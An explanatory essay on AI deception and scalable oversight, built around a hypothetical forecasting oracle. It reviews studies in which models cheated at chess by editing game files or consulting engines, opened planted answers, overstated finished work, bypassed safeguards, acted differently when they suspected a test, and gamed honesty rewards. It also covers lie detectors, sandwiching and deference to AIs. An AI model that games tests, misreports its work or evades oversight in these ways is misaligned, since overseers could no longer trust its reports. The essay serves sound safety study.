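Suppose the oracle forecasts that the tax cut will lower youth unemployment by four points, when the evidence supports only two. It may have made an honest mistake, such as relying on studies from countries with much higher payroll taxes. It may have told the minister what she wanted to hear because she said she liked the plan, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. Or it could be strategic deception, in which the oracle has an aim that the tax cut would serve and put the false number in the forecast because her staff can't check that part of the plan.

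The oracle gives the same number in each case, but a change in circumstances should affect that number differently. A mistake stays about the same whoever asks. A sycophantic oracle will give a lower number to a political rival who hates the plan. An oracle that lies strategically should stop lying whenever it expects someone to check, so this kind of error is the hardest to catch.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy by asking nine AI systems for the probability of an event, with and without a hint about what the user believed or had invested in. The score is the shift in the answer as a share of the largest shift possible in that direction. If a forecast of 60% rises to 64% for an optimistic user, it has moved 4 of the 40 points available, or 10%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest score, 9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest, 35%. The minister's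 staff could run the same test by asking the oracle a question with and without her opinion.

Strategic deception requires more than sycophancy does. The adviser needs an aim that the listener's false belief would serve. It also needs to be able to predict what she will believe and to have some idea of what she can check.

Stockfish has no aim that a lie would serve. It searches for moves that lead to winning positions, and a club player's false belief doesn't improve any position it evaluates. It has no information about her, and it searches the same way with thirty pieces on the board as with six, when she could look up the answer in an endgame tablebase. A general model has read a great deal about people and how they check each other's work, so whether it would deceive depends mostly on whether it has an aim that a lie would serve. Even an ordinary, openly stated aim, such as getting its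 answers approved, would be enough.

### Bluffing at poker and lying in Diplomacy

One objection is that some narrow systems already deceive people. Poker programs bluff because it raises their expected winnings. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a program bets another 100. Its opponent must put in 100 for a chance to win 200, so she breaks even by calling if one bet in three is a bluff. If the program bluffs at that rate, she has no profitable response, even if she knows the rate.

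Cicero, which Meta released in 2022, comes closer to ordinary lying. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and may break their promises. Its developers had tried to make it mostly honest, but in one game, playing as France, it agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea and then promised to defend England if anyone moved there.

| System | Aim a lie would serve | Model of the listener | Idea of what she can check |
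|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, as an adviser | None | None | None |
| Poker program | Winning chips | Likely hands and responses | Opponents can't see its cards |
| Cicero | Winning the game | Predicted moves of each player | Messages are private |
| General model | Depends on its training | Broad knowledge of people | Broad knowledge of audits and tests |

So a narrow system can still deceive people, but its narrowness limits what it can lie about. Cicero lied about armies and fleets, the next moves exposed its lies, and the people it deceived were playing a game that permits lying. Winning didn't depend on what its developers believed about it, so it had no reason to play badly in their tests or to hide a flaw from them.

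A general adviser could have a reason to mislead people about itself, including what it can do, what it is aiming at and whether it ran the checks it reports. A poker player has to wonder whether a program is bluffing, but not whether it has tampered with the deck. An adviser's lies about itself are worse than its other lies because they undermine the methods for catching those lies. If staff test the adviser's honesty by asking it questions, a deceptive adviser can lie in the test too.

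### Models that tampered with the chess game

In early 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had seven general models play a chess game they had almost no hope of winning. The prompt told them to play Black and beat a powerful chess engine, which was Stockfish, and invited them to look around first. The models entered their moves by typing commands into the computer that ran the game, so they could also reach its files.

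*More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its chess games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote in its scratchpad that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that recorded where the pieces stood, and its opponent resigned. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) describes how some models ran a copy of Stockfish to choose their moves. TIME reported that the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried such tricks only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

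The experiment is relevant to deception because it shows a general model, o1-preview, pursuing its aim outside the game by editing a file. Stockfish, in the same losing position, can only make another chess move. Editing a file isn't a lie to the user, though, and o1-preview wrote its plan where the researchers could read it.

Critics objected to the set-up. The prompt asked for a win, encouraged exploration and didn't forbid editing files, so a person with the same instructions might have taken the task for a puzzle about getting around the engine. They also objected to the word "hacking", which suggested breaking through security when there was hardly any. Others replied that the models behaved very differently under the same prompt, probably because some were less inclined than others to respect what the user intended. The cheating also rarely worked. In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly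 Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, Alfaro points out that only o1-preview won by breaking the rules, in 6% of its games.

*Winning at All Cost* (2025) found similar behaviour in a much simpler board game. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the board so that it already had two in a row, and one model proposed changing the code so that a full board counted as its win. Some of these responses came from prompts labelled "creative" or "evil", so the prompts' wording may again explain part of the result.

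Phan and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly, using a 2026 version of the chess experiment by Dean Valentine in which the model could secretly ask a second chess engine for moves. The original prompt said that the test measured the model's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues changed only that sentence, to say that the test measured chess ability "with other players". Each figure is the share of 20 games in which the model consulted the second engine.

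| Model | Original sentence | Changed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30% | 0% |

The critics were therefore largely right about the prompt. An impossible task leaves a model unsure what the user wants, and most of the cheating stopped when the task sounded possible. But some models cheat in games they could win. In *CheatBench*'s own chess and Go games, the model starts from a favourable position against another model and can also access an engine. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to use the engine, while GPT-6 Sol tried in 82% of games and Grok 4.7 in all of them.

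### How often general models mislead people

Most of the dishonesty documented in general models is petty. When OpenAI published a study of scheming in September 2025, its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the company hadn't seen consequential scheming in real use. But he said ChatGPT might claim to have done a great job on a website when it hadn't, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI research finds AI models can scheme and deliberately deceive users* (2025). Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes similar behavior in models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't.

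These failures mostly occur on difficult tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. Training can produce this pattern without any strategy on the model's part, although a strategic liar would produce it too. If graders penalise the false reports they recognise and reward the ones they miss, the model will learn to be honest only where people can check, even if it doesn't know that anyone is checking. Hardly anyone can check a six-year forecast, so the oracle could mislead the minister about it without planning to.

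The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes* calls such habits reflexes and distinguishes them from the flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex persists even when it no longer earns reward, for example when a user makes it clear that exaggeration won't impress her. This makes reflexes easier to study, since a model that can't drop a habit when it stops earning reward probably won't hide it during a test either.

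Across the ten categories of *CheatBench*, the average cheating score ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In most categories, a model counts as cheating if it deliberately opens a planted answer, even if it then admits doing so, so the scores aren't rates of lying. They also don't estimate how often models cheat in ordinary work, because the tests are designed to tempt them.

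In one test, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its ability. After a checker rejected seven of its designs, the model found a colleague's submission. It wrote that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, but its next command opened the file. This is hard to call a mistake, because the model had just stated the rule it broke, but it's also a strange way to deceive anyone. To tell mistakes from deliberate choices, researchers at Anthropic look at what a model seemed to believe, what else it could have done and how it acts in slightly different runs. They are cautious about its written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

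Evidence from real use is more reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes what the company found when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model worked around safeguards, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, or launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. It did so to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a separate goal. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. But the company also reports that the model is among the best it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Monitoring is less likely to catch deception by a model with those skills, so finding none is weaker evidence than it would be for a model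 without them.

### When a model suspects a test

A strategic deceiver would behave best when it thought it was being tested. In *CheatBench*, models that said they suspected the task was an honesty test cheated in 74.6% of episodes, while the others cheated in 62.3%. Finding the planted answer made some models suspicious, and models that never found it had less chance to cheat, so the gap doesn't show that suspicion causes cheating. Still, a model that cheats after writing that the answer looks like bait isn't hiding its behaviour very strategically.

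Results from other tests are less comforting. During a survey about power-seeking, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that had already been trained against scheming reasoned that the survey would show whether it was safe and that it wanted to pass. It concluded that it should probably choose the options that gave it the least power. In one published scenario, recent models almost always objected to instructions to dismiss animal welfare, but they objected inconsistently when researchers reworded the scenario, so they may have learned how to answer a well-known test.

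A test can also miss a model that recognises it is being tested but doesn't write that down. OpenAI therefore tracks how often its models reason about being graded. It later added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the findings about test recognition.

### What honesty training achieves

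Training can greatly reduce measured dishonesty. In the 2025 study, OpenAI taught models to consult written rules against scheming before answering. The Rush News' *OpenAI reports 30× drop in AI ‘scheming’ with new alignment method* describes the resulting drop and adds that rare failures persisted. Part of the drop came from the models recognising that they were being tested. Gains on narrower measures have also been large. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised its own coding work dishonestly 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which takes the figures from Anthropic's system card.

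Progress hasn't been steady, though. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have finished a task. But it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to say something it knows is false when it judges the harm to be low.

Asking for honesty helps with some models. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to each task, GPT-6 Astra's average score fell from 47% to 3% and Fable 5.1's from 46% to 13%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only from 75% to 59%, and it rose to 80% when they told the model to do its own work. Users can't think of every rule in advance, so a model that behaves only when someone states the rule will still misbehave when they leave one out.

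A model can also learn to earn an honesty reward, like any other reward, without doing what people want. Anthropic had to undo part of one training run after its agents learned to collect an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. Punishing lies may also teach a model to tell subtler ones, as Gulf News' *AI that lies?* notes.

One way around this is to check the model's internal activity as well as what it writes. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained a simple classifier to recognise lies from that activity. Human or AI graders then compared the model's answers during training. Answers the classifier flagged as suspicious went to an expensive grader who reliably preferred the truth, and the rest went to a cheap one that a plausible lie could fool.

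They tried this on Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. With the detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, the rate of undetected deception after training fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. This is encouraging because larger models might have become better at evading the detector instead. But 14% is still a lot, given that the detector caught 99% of the original lies. Training had presumably moved the models towards lies that it missed.

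The detector also worked much less well when it was trained on a different kind of conversation than the one it was tested on. When set to catch 90% of lies, the detector trained on matching data wrongly flagged about 3 of every 1,000 honest answers from a Llama model, while detectors trained on other data flagged between 37 and 140. For a Qwen model, one of the detectors trained on other data flagged at least 430. Someone would have to check every flagged answer, which removes much of the benefit of a detector.

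Hollinsworth and colleagues call their test somewhat contrived, because anyone who read the conversation could spot the lie. They also didn't test reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The minister's staff would have no labelled lies about her question to train a detector on, so they would have to use one trained on another subject, and this method works worst in that case.

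### Why good behaviour on small questions proves little

A chess engine earns trust through its results because its mistakes don't depend on whether anyone will check them. Suppose the staff think there is a 10% chance that their oracle is a deceiver, one that answers routine questions honestly and lies only when the stakes are high. Bayes' rule tells them how a record of good answers should change this estimate:

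new odds = old odds × P(record if deceptive) / P(record if honest)

An honest oracle and a deceptive one would give the same routine answers, so if the chance of a deceiver starts at 10%, it is still 10% after a thousand correct answers. The same record would almost rule out a careless oracle, because one that got 1% of its answers wrong would have only a 0.004% chance of getting a thousand right in a row.

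The record is more useful if deceivers sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a deceiver misjudged the stakes and told a detectable lie on average once per thousand routine questions. It would have about a 37% chance of answering a thousand without such a lie, so a clean record would lower the staff's estimate that the oracle is a deceiver from 10% to about 4%. They could learn faster by staging questions that looked important, but only if the oracle couldn't tell them from real ones. A national tax plan comes with months of correspondence and news coverage, which would be hard to fake.

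A model's record can be misleading even if the model has no strategy. Phan and colleagues tested Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with Meta's own software for using tools, then with a general-purpose alternative. The model's average cheating rate across nine categories rose from 42% to 97%, and its rate in creative writing rose from 0% to 100%. Someone who had seen only the first creative writing result would have thought the model was completely honest at that task.

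### An oracle with nothing to gain

These models were all trained with rewards for approval or success. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that an oracle doesn't need that kind of training, so it needn't have any goal that lying would help it achieve. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into the ability to act, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence, and propose limiting the first two while increasing the third.

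*CheatBench* shows how hard it is to remove unwanted aims from a finished model. Scientist AI is intended to avoid creating them. Its training data separate claims from facts, and for each reported claim the predictor must consider whether people made it because it is true. If ten newspapers report that a tax cut created jobs, the cut may have worked, or all ten may have copied one press release. The predictor would have to weigh both explanations, whereas a model that imitates text would learn to repeat the claim.

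Training a disinterested predictor pushes its answers towards the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and the data, with no reward for their effects on anyone. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* defines honesty as giving those probabilities, so an honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor. If the design worked, it would remove sycophancy and strategic deception but leave ordinary mistakes. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says such a system might withhold what it knows but wouldn't lie.

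The paper also limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

We can group the predictors that training could start from by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most R times C. If R were one in a billion, that limit would be one in a million for a C of 1,000, and 10% for a C of 100 million.

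Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny. To get a disastrous plan past the system's safety layer, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and few predictors would do that by chance. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

The main question is whether C is small. My numbers were invented, and the theorem assumes a limit on C rather than proving one. A predictor has to model people who plan and deceive, and critics of such designs worry that it could develop a planner because planning helps it predict. The paper replies that a planner would gain nothing in training from steering its answers, and that coordinated false answers would make its predictions worse. This reply is good if the false answers are common, but less convincing if they are confined to a few questions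 unlike anything in the data, because they would then hardly affect the training score.

The argument also covers only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. It might not cover a single inflated forecast about payroll taxes, even if that forecast did serious damage. The paper concedes that a predictor could hold beliefs it never puts into words, so people might not learn everything it knows by asking. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* goes further and predicts that the design would have the same alignment failures as agents.

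Progress so far is mostly theoretical. The July 2026 paper specifies what the software that separates claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't supply a finished method. Its accuracy guarantees apply as computing power grows without limit. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

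The design also has to compete with agents that companies already sell. Bengio told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he now believes developers can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, and that it need not cost more than current models. The July proof doesn't cover the extension to agents. Critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory. They also fear it will arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

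## Is practice with partly superhuman models a rehearsal for a general oracle?

Most people who ask an AI for advice use an ordinary commercial model, so it matters whether they can learn to get good answers from one. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed that researchers practise this on models that already knew more than some people about some subjects. She wanted them to use language models rather than game-playing programs, which makes the practice more like using an oracle.

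### Drawing out what a model knows

Cotra's main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. It had been trained on a vast amount of medical writing, and she thought it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But it had learned to predict text, so if someone described a symptom, it might continue as a random internet user would. The challenge was to get the better advice out of it, and to tell whether that had worked, using only people with less medical knowledge than the model contained.

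Cotra called such a model "narrowly superhuman", meaning that it could outperform a particular group of people at a particular task. GPT-3 could be superhuman compared with Reddit users and still be worse than any doctor. That makes an experiment possible, which she called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

1. Researchers choose a task on which the model could do better than non-experts but not as well as experts.
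2. The non-experts question or train the model until they are satisfied with its answers. They get no help from the experts, not even anything the experts have already written.
3. The experts score the result and compare it with what the model does under their own supervision.

The non-experts are in much the same position as the minister's staff, except that someone can mark their work afterwards. Cotra also suggested having people who can't program supervise a model that writes code.

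She thought AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, was a less useful case, although it plays Go better than any human. A program can score every game as a win or a loss, and training on that score is enough to bring out the system's full ability, so nobody has to work out how to supervise it. Clear results make a game-playing program easy to trust, but they also make it poor practice for tasks that have no such score, such as giving health advice.

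Sandwiching needs experts who know more than the model, and there might be no such experts for an oracle. Cotra argued that the methods may keep working even then. She saw no particular reason why they should fail once a model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better, if they had already worked in several subjects and for people at several levels of skill, and no expert knowledge had slipped into them.

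### Is a language model narrow at all?

One commenter on the proposal objected to the word "narrowly", arguing that if GPT-3 contained more medical knowledge than the average person has, it also contained more knowledge of chemistry, mechanics and politics. A tool that got good medical advice out of it would therefore probably get good advice on anything. The commenter considered AlphaGo truly narrow because it contained only knowledge of Go.

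Another commenter thought a language model could still be superhuman in a narrow way. For example, predicting a drug's side effects might take only 15 facts about the patient and a small network, and GPT-3 could have learned to do this from Reddit posts. Combining knowledge from different subjects would be much harder. The first commenter replied that GPT-3 was already fairly good at combining facts.

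Cotra agreed that the name was awkward, but kept "superhuman" because she wanted people to practise supervising a model that could outperform them. She also agreed that the best tasks were those a model could do well but did badly because it wasn't trying to help.

The first commenter seems to have been right, since general models now outperform experts in several fields. This makes the practice more relevant, because researchers are testing the same kind of system that a general oracle would be. But a general model giving health advice can also draw on everything else it knows, including how people judge advice. Safe results from a model that knew only medicine would be little evidence for the safety of one that also understood its judges.

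### When the judges reward what looks good

Another commenter expected any method that relied on human feedback to produce something "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". The commenter compared the problem to drawing up a contract, where a business owner who doesn't know the law relies on a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants. People have had centuries to solve this problem, yet an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually still get a better contract.

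*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides direct evidence for the worry about feedback. It reports experiments with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. After the training, people approved of the answers more, but the answers were not necessarily more correct. People also became worse at judging them, because the wrong answers were more convincing. When the researchers trained on a better reward, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. So the problem seems to be rewards that a convincing wrong answer can earn, rather than training with rewards in general.

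Cotra agreed that this was a major problem, and partly for this reason wanted to keep experts completely out of the training. Experts would score the result afterwards, and would notice if the method had only taught the model to impress non-experts. This is a good answer as long as such experts exist.

Other commenters doubted that the practice would be hard enough. Developers could train a model on a collection of expert medical advice, which would improve its answers without teaching anyone how to supervise it. People also largely agree on what good medical advice is, but experts who knew all the facts might still disagree about how much tax revenue a minister should give up to get more young people into work.

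### When the model is not an opponent

The most serious objection concerns strategic deception, especially what Cotra and her critics call a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well only until people can no longer stop it. As far as anyone could tell, GPT-3 had no such plan, so a method that got honest health advice from it would still be untested against a model trying to defeat that method. The chess advisers that Miller and colleagues proposed would provide such a test, but only in chess.

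Cotra conceded that this was a weakness of her proposal. She expected smaller deceptions to appear first, while models were still too weak to do catastrophic harm, and hoped researchers could learn from those deceptions. She also thought much of the danger from AI came from more ordinary failures, which the practice would address better.

In his notes on a draft, Yudkowsky wanted researchers to find out what a model was thinking instead of only training it from outside. He thought tools for doing this might give people a few warnings, but that the warnings would stop once a model could hide its thoughts from the tools undetected. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that such tools would come too late against a model already trying to trick them. He hoped to use them during training to keep a model from becoming deceptive at all.

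Small deceptions did come first, as Cotra predicted. But Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, argued in late 2025 that these were easy cases, because the models wrote down their bad reasons where people could read them and researchers could provoke the behaviour with invented scenarios. Practice in correcting such models may not prepare people to correct one that deceives skilfully.

### When greater ability changes the conditions

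Even without deception, a method might depend on something that stops being true as models improve. Yudkowsky listed several possibilities. The AI in the experiment may not have been able to model human psychology in detail. The researchers may have searched only lightly for high-scoring answers, when a harder search would have found some that fooled the judges. Or the model may have faced the same kinds of situations in testing as in training, which would no longer be true if a powerful AI changed the world around it.

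He didn't think this made the work useless. He wanted researchers to list the conditions in their experiment that might be necessary for its success. He also agreed with Cotra that his attitude was one of "cautious relative optimism" compared with his view of most other work on the problem.

Hubinger's complaint was more practical. He expected that people trying to make a model give useful medical advice would spend most of their time on details of medicine. He preferred asking them to make language models answer honestly. Cotra replied that they might then focus on lies that people could easily spot, and never work on questions where the model knew more than they did. Hubinger said he hadn't considered that and found the proposal more convincing afterwards.

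Cotra later argued in an essay that ordinary training with only naive safety measures would probably lead to an AI takeover. When a reader asked whether she had changed her mind about sandwiching, she said she was "still fairly optimistic". She had deliberately left the better methods out of that essay. She thought careful versions of debate and similar methods could make a significant difference, and that sandwiching could test them.

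### What sandwiching experiments have found

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first such experiment, in a simplified form. They gave people four-option multiple-choice questions and a chat model that often made mistakes. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about stories of around 5,000 words, and people had only five minutes per question so that they couldn't read the whole story. The researchers used published estimates in place of the experts.

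| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, by the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than either the model alone or people working alone, and closed more than half of the gap between their unaided score and the experts' score. They learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic. Some started a new conversation for each answer option and asked whether it was true or false, to see whether the model contradicted itself.

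The experiment had only five participants for each set, and the researchers excluded the best one from each because that person, unaided, did better than the model. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which nobody could do for the minister. On the exam questions, using the model raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy justified. At the highest confidence level, 99%, their combined vote was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues say the method isn't good enough for high-stakes use.

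People disagree about what the result means for stronger models. In a 2025 discussion of Hubinger's views, one commenter said that sandwiching had "worked wonderfully" and saw this as evidence that people and weaker AIs could supervise a stronger one. Another replied that people working with the model beat the model alone only because they were still better at some parts of the task, an advantage they would lose to a broadly superhuman AI. The second commenter was more impressed that people beat their own unaided score, since they must have drawn knowledge from the model that they lacked themselves. But this might not work with a superhuman model. Models learn from text in which many human experts give correct answers, so the right prompt may get a model to answer like one of them, but the text contains no superhuman experts to imitate.

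The reply about complementary skills fits the evidence from medicine and other fields, where a person working with an AI tended to do worse than the AI alone if the AI was better than the person. On the exam questions, the model scored 57.2% without special prompting, the same as the people, so each had a good chance of correcting the other.

More recently, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ways of helping people check facts in AI answers (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). An AI assistant made human checkers more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that checkers who get a persuasive explanation with every answer might always defer to the AI, which would leave little point in having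 them.

The newest explicit sandwiching test closely resembles the problem of the business owner and her lawyer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who want a website but can't specify one in professional detail. The system breaks the job into small decisions and asks users to choose or rank options, though they can also answer that they don't know or don't care. A model then writes a requirements document, which is scored by the share of the user's intended requirements it satisfies.

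| Model writing the document | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The researchers highlight a 54% improvement, which is Gemini's gain over ordinary conversation. But Gemini did worse with ordinary conversation than with no conversation at all. The gain over no conversation is 19% for Gemini and less than 4% for Claude. In these 37 tests, another language model simulated the users and an AI did the scoring. One real non-expert tried the system on ten cases, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions.

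Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, with a training signal based only on how often simulated users said they didn't care. This raised the average score from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards from the expert evaluation raised it to 0.559, so most of the improvement came from those rewards, which an oracle's users might not have.

Structured questions could help the minister explain what she wants, such as which young people should benefit and how much she is willing to spend. They wouldn't tell her whether the tax cut would work. In this experiment the right answer was whatever the user intended, but employers' response to a tax cut doesn't depend on what the minister intended.

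### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Researchers can run many more of these tests if a weak model plays the part of the non-experts. It labels examples, a stronger model learns from the labels, and the researchers see how much of the stronger model's ability comes through. They measure this as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best score − teacher's score)

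The student's best score is its score at full capability. If the teacher scores 60% and the student's best score is 80%, a student that scores 70% after learning from the teacher has a PGR of 0.5.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a test with two small open models as teacher and student. Two human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days, or 800 hours summed across the agents, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

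The agents could submit their ideas to a server that scored them. That is very different from supervising an oracle, where people would have to get the method right without a score to confirm it. Anthropic says in its technical write-up that the agents exploited the scoring in ways it hadn't anticipated. It says the main difficulty is now designing tests that agents can optimise without overfitting (learning the quirks of a test instead of solving the problem). According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results vanished in production.

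A paper from August with the same main title, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reported more encouraging results on transfer. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. Their best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and in a separate audit that used longer conversations. This is the sort of evidence Cotra hoped for, although the larger model may be only modestly more capable.

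*Trust Functions* (2026) tested whether training a strong model through a series of intermediate models works better than training it directly. The researchers trained a filter to predict, from a teacher model's internal activity, which of its labels were correct. A student learned only from the labels the filter trusted, then became the teacher of a stronger student. The strongest student did better this way than when the first teacher trained it directly. But the filter presumably had to learn from some questions with known answers, and the researchers tested it on new data from the same subject areas. It might not work on a subject where nobody could tell which labels were correct.

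### What would justify deferring to an AI

If the minister can't check an oracle's advice, following it means deferring to the oracle. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a more extreme case, in which people let AI systems do nearly all the work of making their successors safe and deciding how to handle the risks. It treats deception separately from other problems and assumes that people have ruled out scheming by some other means, because a scheming AI could make any test of its behaviour misleading.

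People would then have to show that good behaviour on tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't. Redwood Research suggests several kinds of test:

- An AI could work on a field that humans already understand well, such as string theory, after developers remove the known results from its training data. People could then see whether it makes sensible progress from an early stage.
- It could try to reproduce research that its authors never published.
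- It could make forecasts without any direct training in forecasting, which would test its judgement on questions that events later settle.
- Developers could train versions of the AI with weaker supervision on shorter tasks, and measure how much worse they do on longer tasks that are harder to check.

The last test is a more general version of sandwiching. If a model's behaviour hardly depended on the quality of supervision, people would have some reason to expect it to stay good where they could no longer supervise the model. If it got steadily worse as supervision weakened, they could estimate where it would become unacceptable.

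An AI's speed may be a bigger obstacle than the length of time it works unsupervised. Before letting an AI work unsupervised for five months, developers can run a one-month trial and then extrapolate by only a factor of five. But an AI working 50 times faster than people could do years of human work in that month. On subjects such as strategy or philosophy, checking the work might take people nearly as long as doing it.

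Redwood Research therefore favours deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, since people can check them more easily and they are less likely to scheme. It hopes that such AIs would improve their successors' alignment and judgement, so that the first ones wouldn't need to be perfect. But it expects the testing to be hard, especially if it is rushed, and doesn't think the tests would give high assurance.

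### Small steps or a break

The case for optimism is that no generation of models has to be much more capable than the last. A commenter replying to Hubinger in 2025 compared supervising successive models to mathematical induction. If today's model is trustworthy, it can help people supervise the next, only slightly smarter one, and so on. People can also learn from failures along the way, as engineers do when a bridge collapses.

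Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working. He worried, among other things, that exponential progress keeps widening the gap between one model and the next. Another commenter replied that this depends on how capability is measured. If successive models can complete tasks of one, two, four and eight hours, the gap in hours doubles each time, but each model still handles tasks twice as long as the last one could. On scales like Elo ratings, recent progress has looked more like a straight line. Neither scale directly measures whether one model can supervise the next, so researchers would do better to test that at each step.

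Hubinger also worried that a misaligned model might help design its successor and pass its own aims on, even if it never became powerful enough to take control itself. A chain of models can shrink a flaw or enlarge it. If each generation reduces a flaw by 10%, about 12% of it remains after 20 generations. If each enlarges it by 10%, the flaw ends up almost seven times as large. These numbers are invented, but the steps are equally small in both chains, so the size of the steps doesn't determine whether the flaw shrinks or grows.

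A run of successes is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if every generation were equally risky, ten successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% per generation, at the usual 95% confidence level. Experiments within each generation can add a great deal of evidence, but only if they resemble how people will use the next model.

Cotra and her critics therefore disagree mainly about whether a method's success with one model is good evidence that it will work with the next. Some of the critics' reasons for expecting it to stop working are easier to test than others. If people can supervise a model only while they are better at part of the task, their contribution should shrink as models improve, and researchers can measure that. If models can't be made to outperform the human experts whose writing they were trained on, they should stop improving on hard questions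 once they match those experts. GPT-6 Astra's corrections to physicists' solutions suggest there is no such limit for calculations, though developers can train models on calculations with known answers.

A model that behaved well because it recognised the test could get the same scores on both measurements as it would if the method were still working, so neither would expose it.
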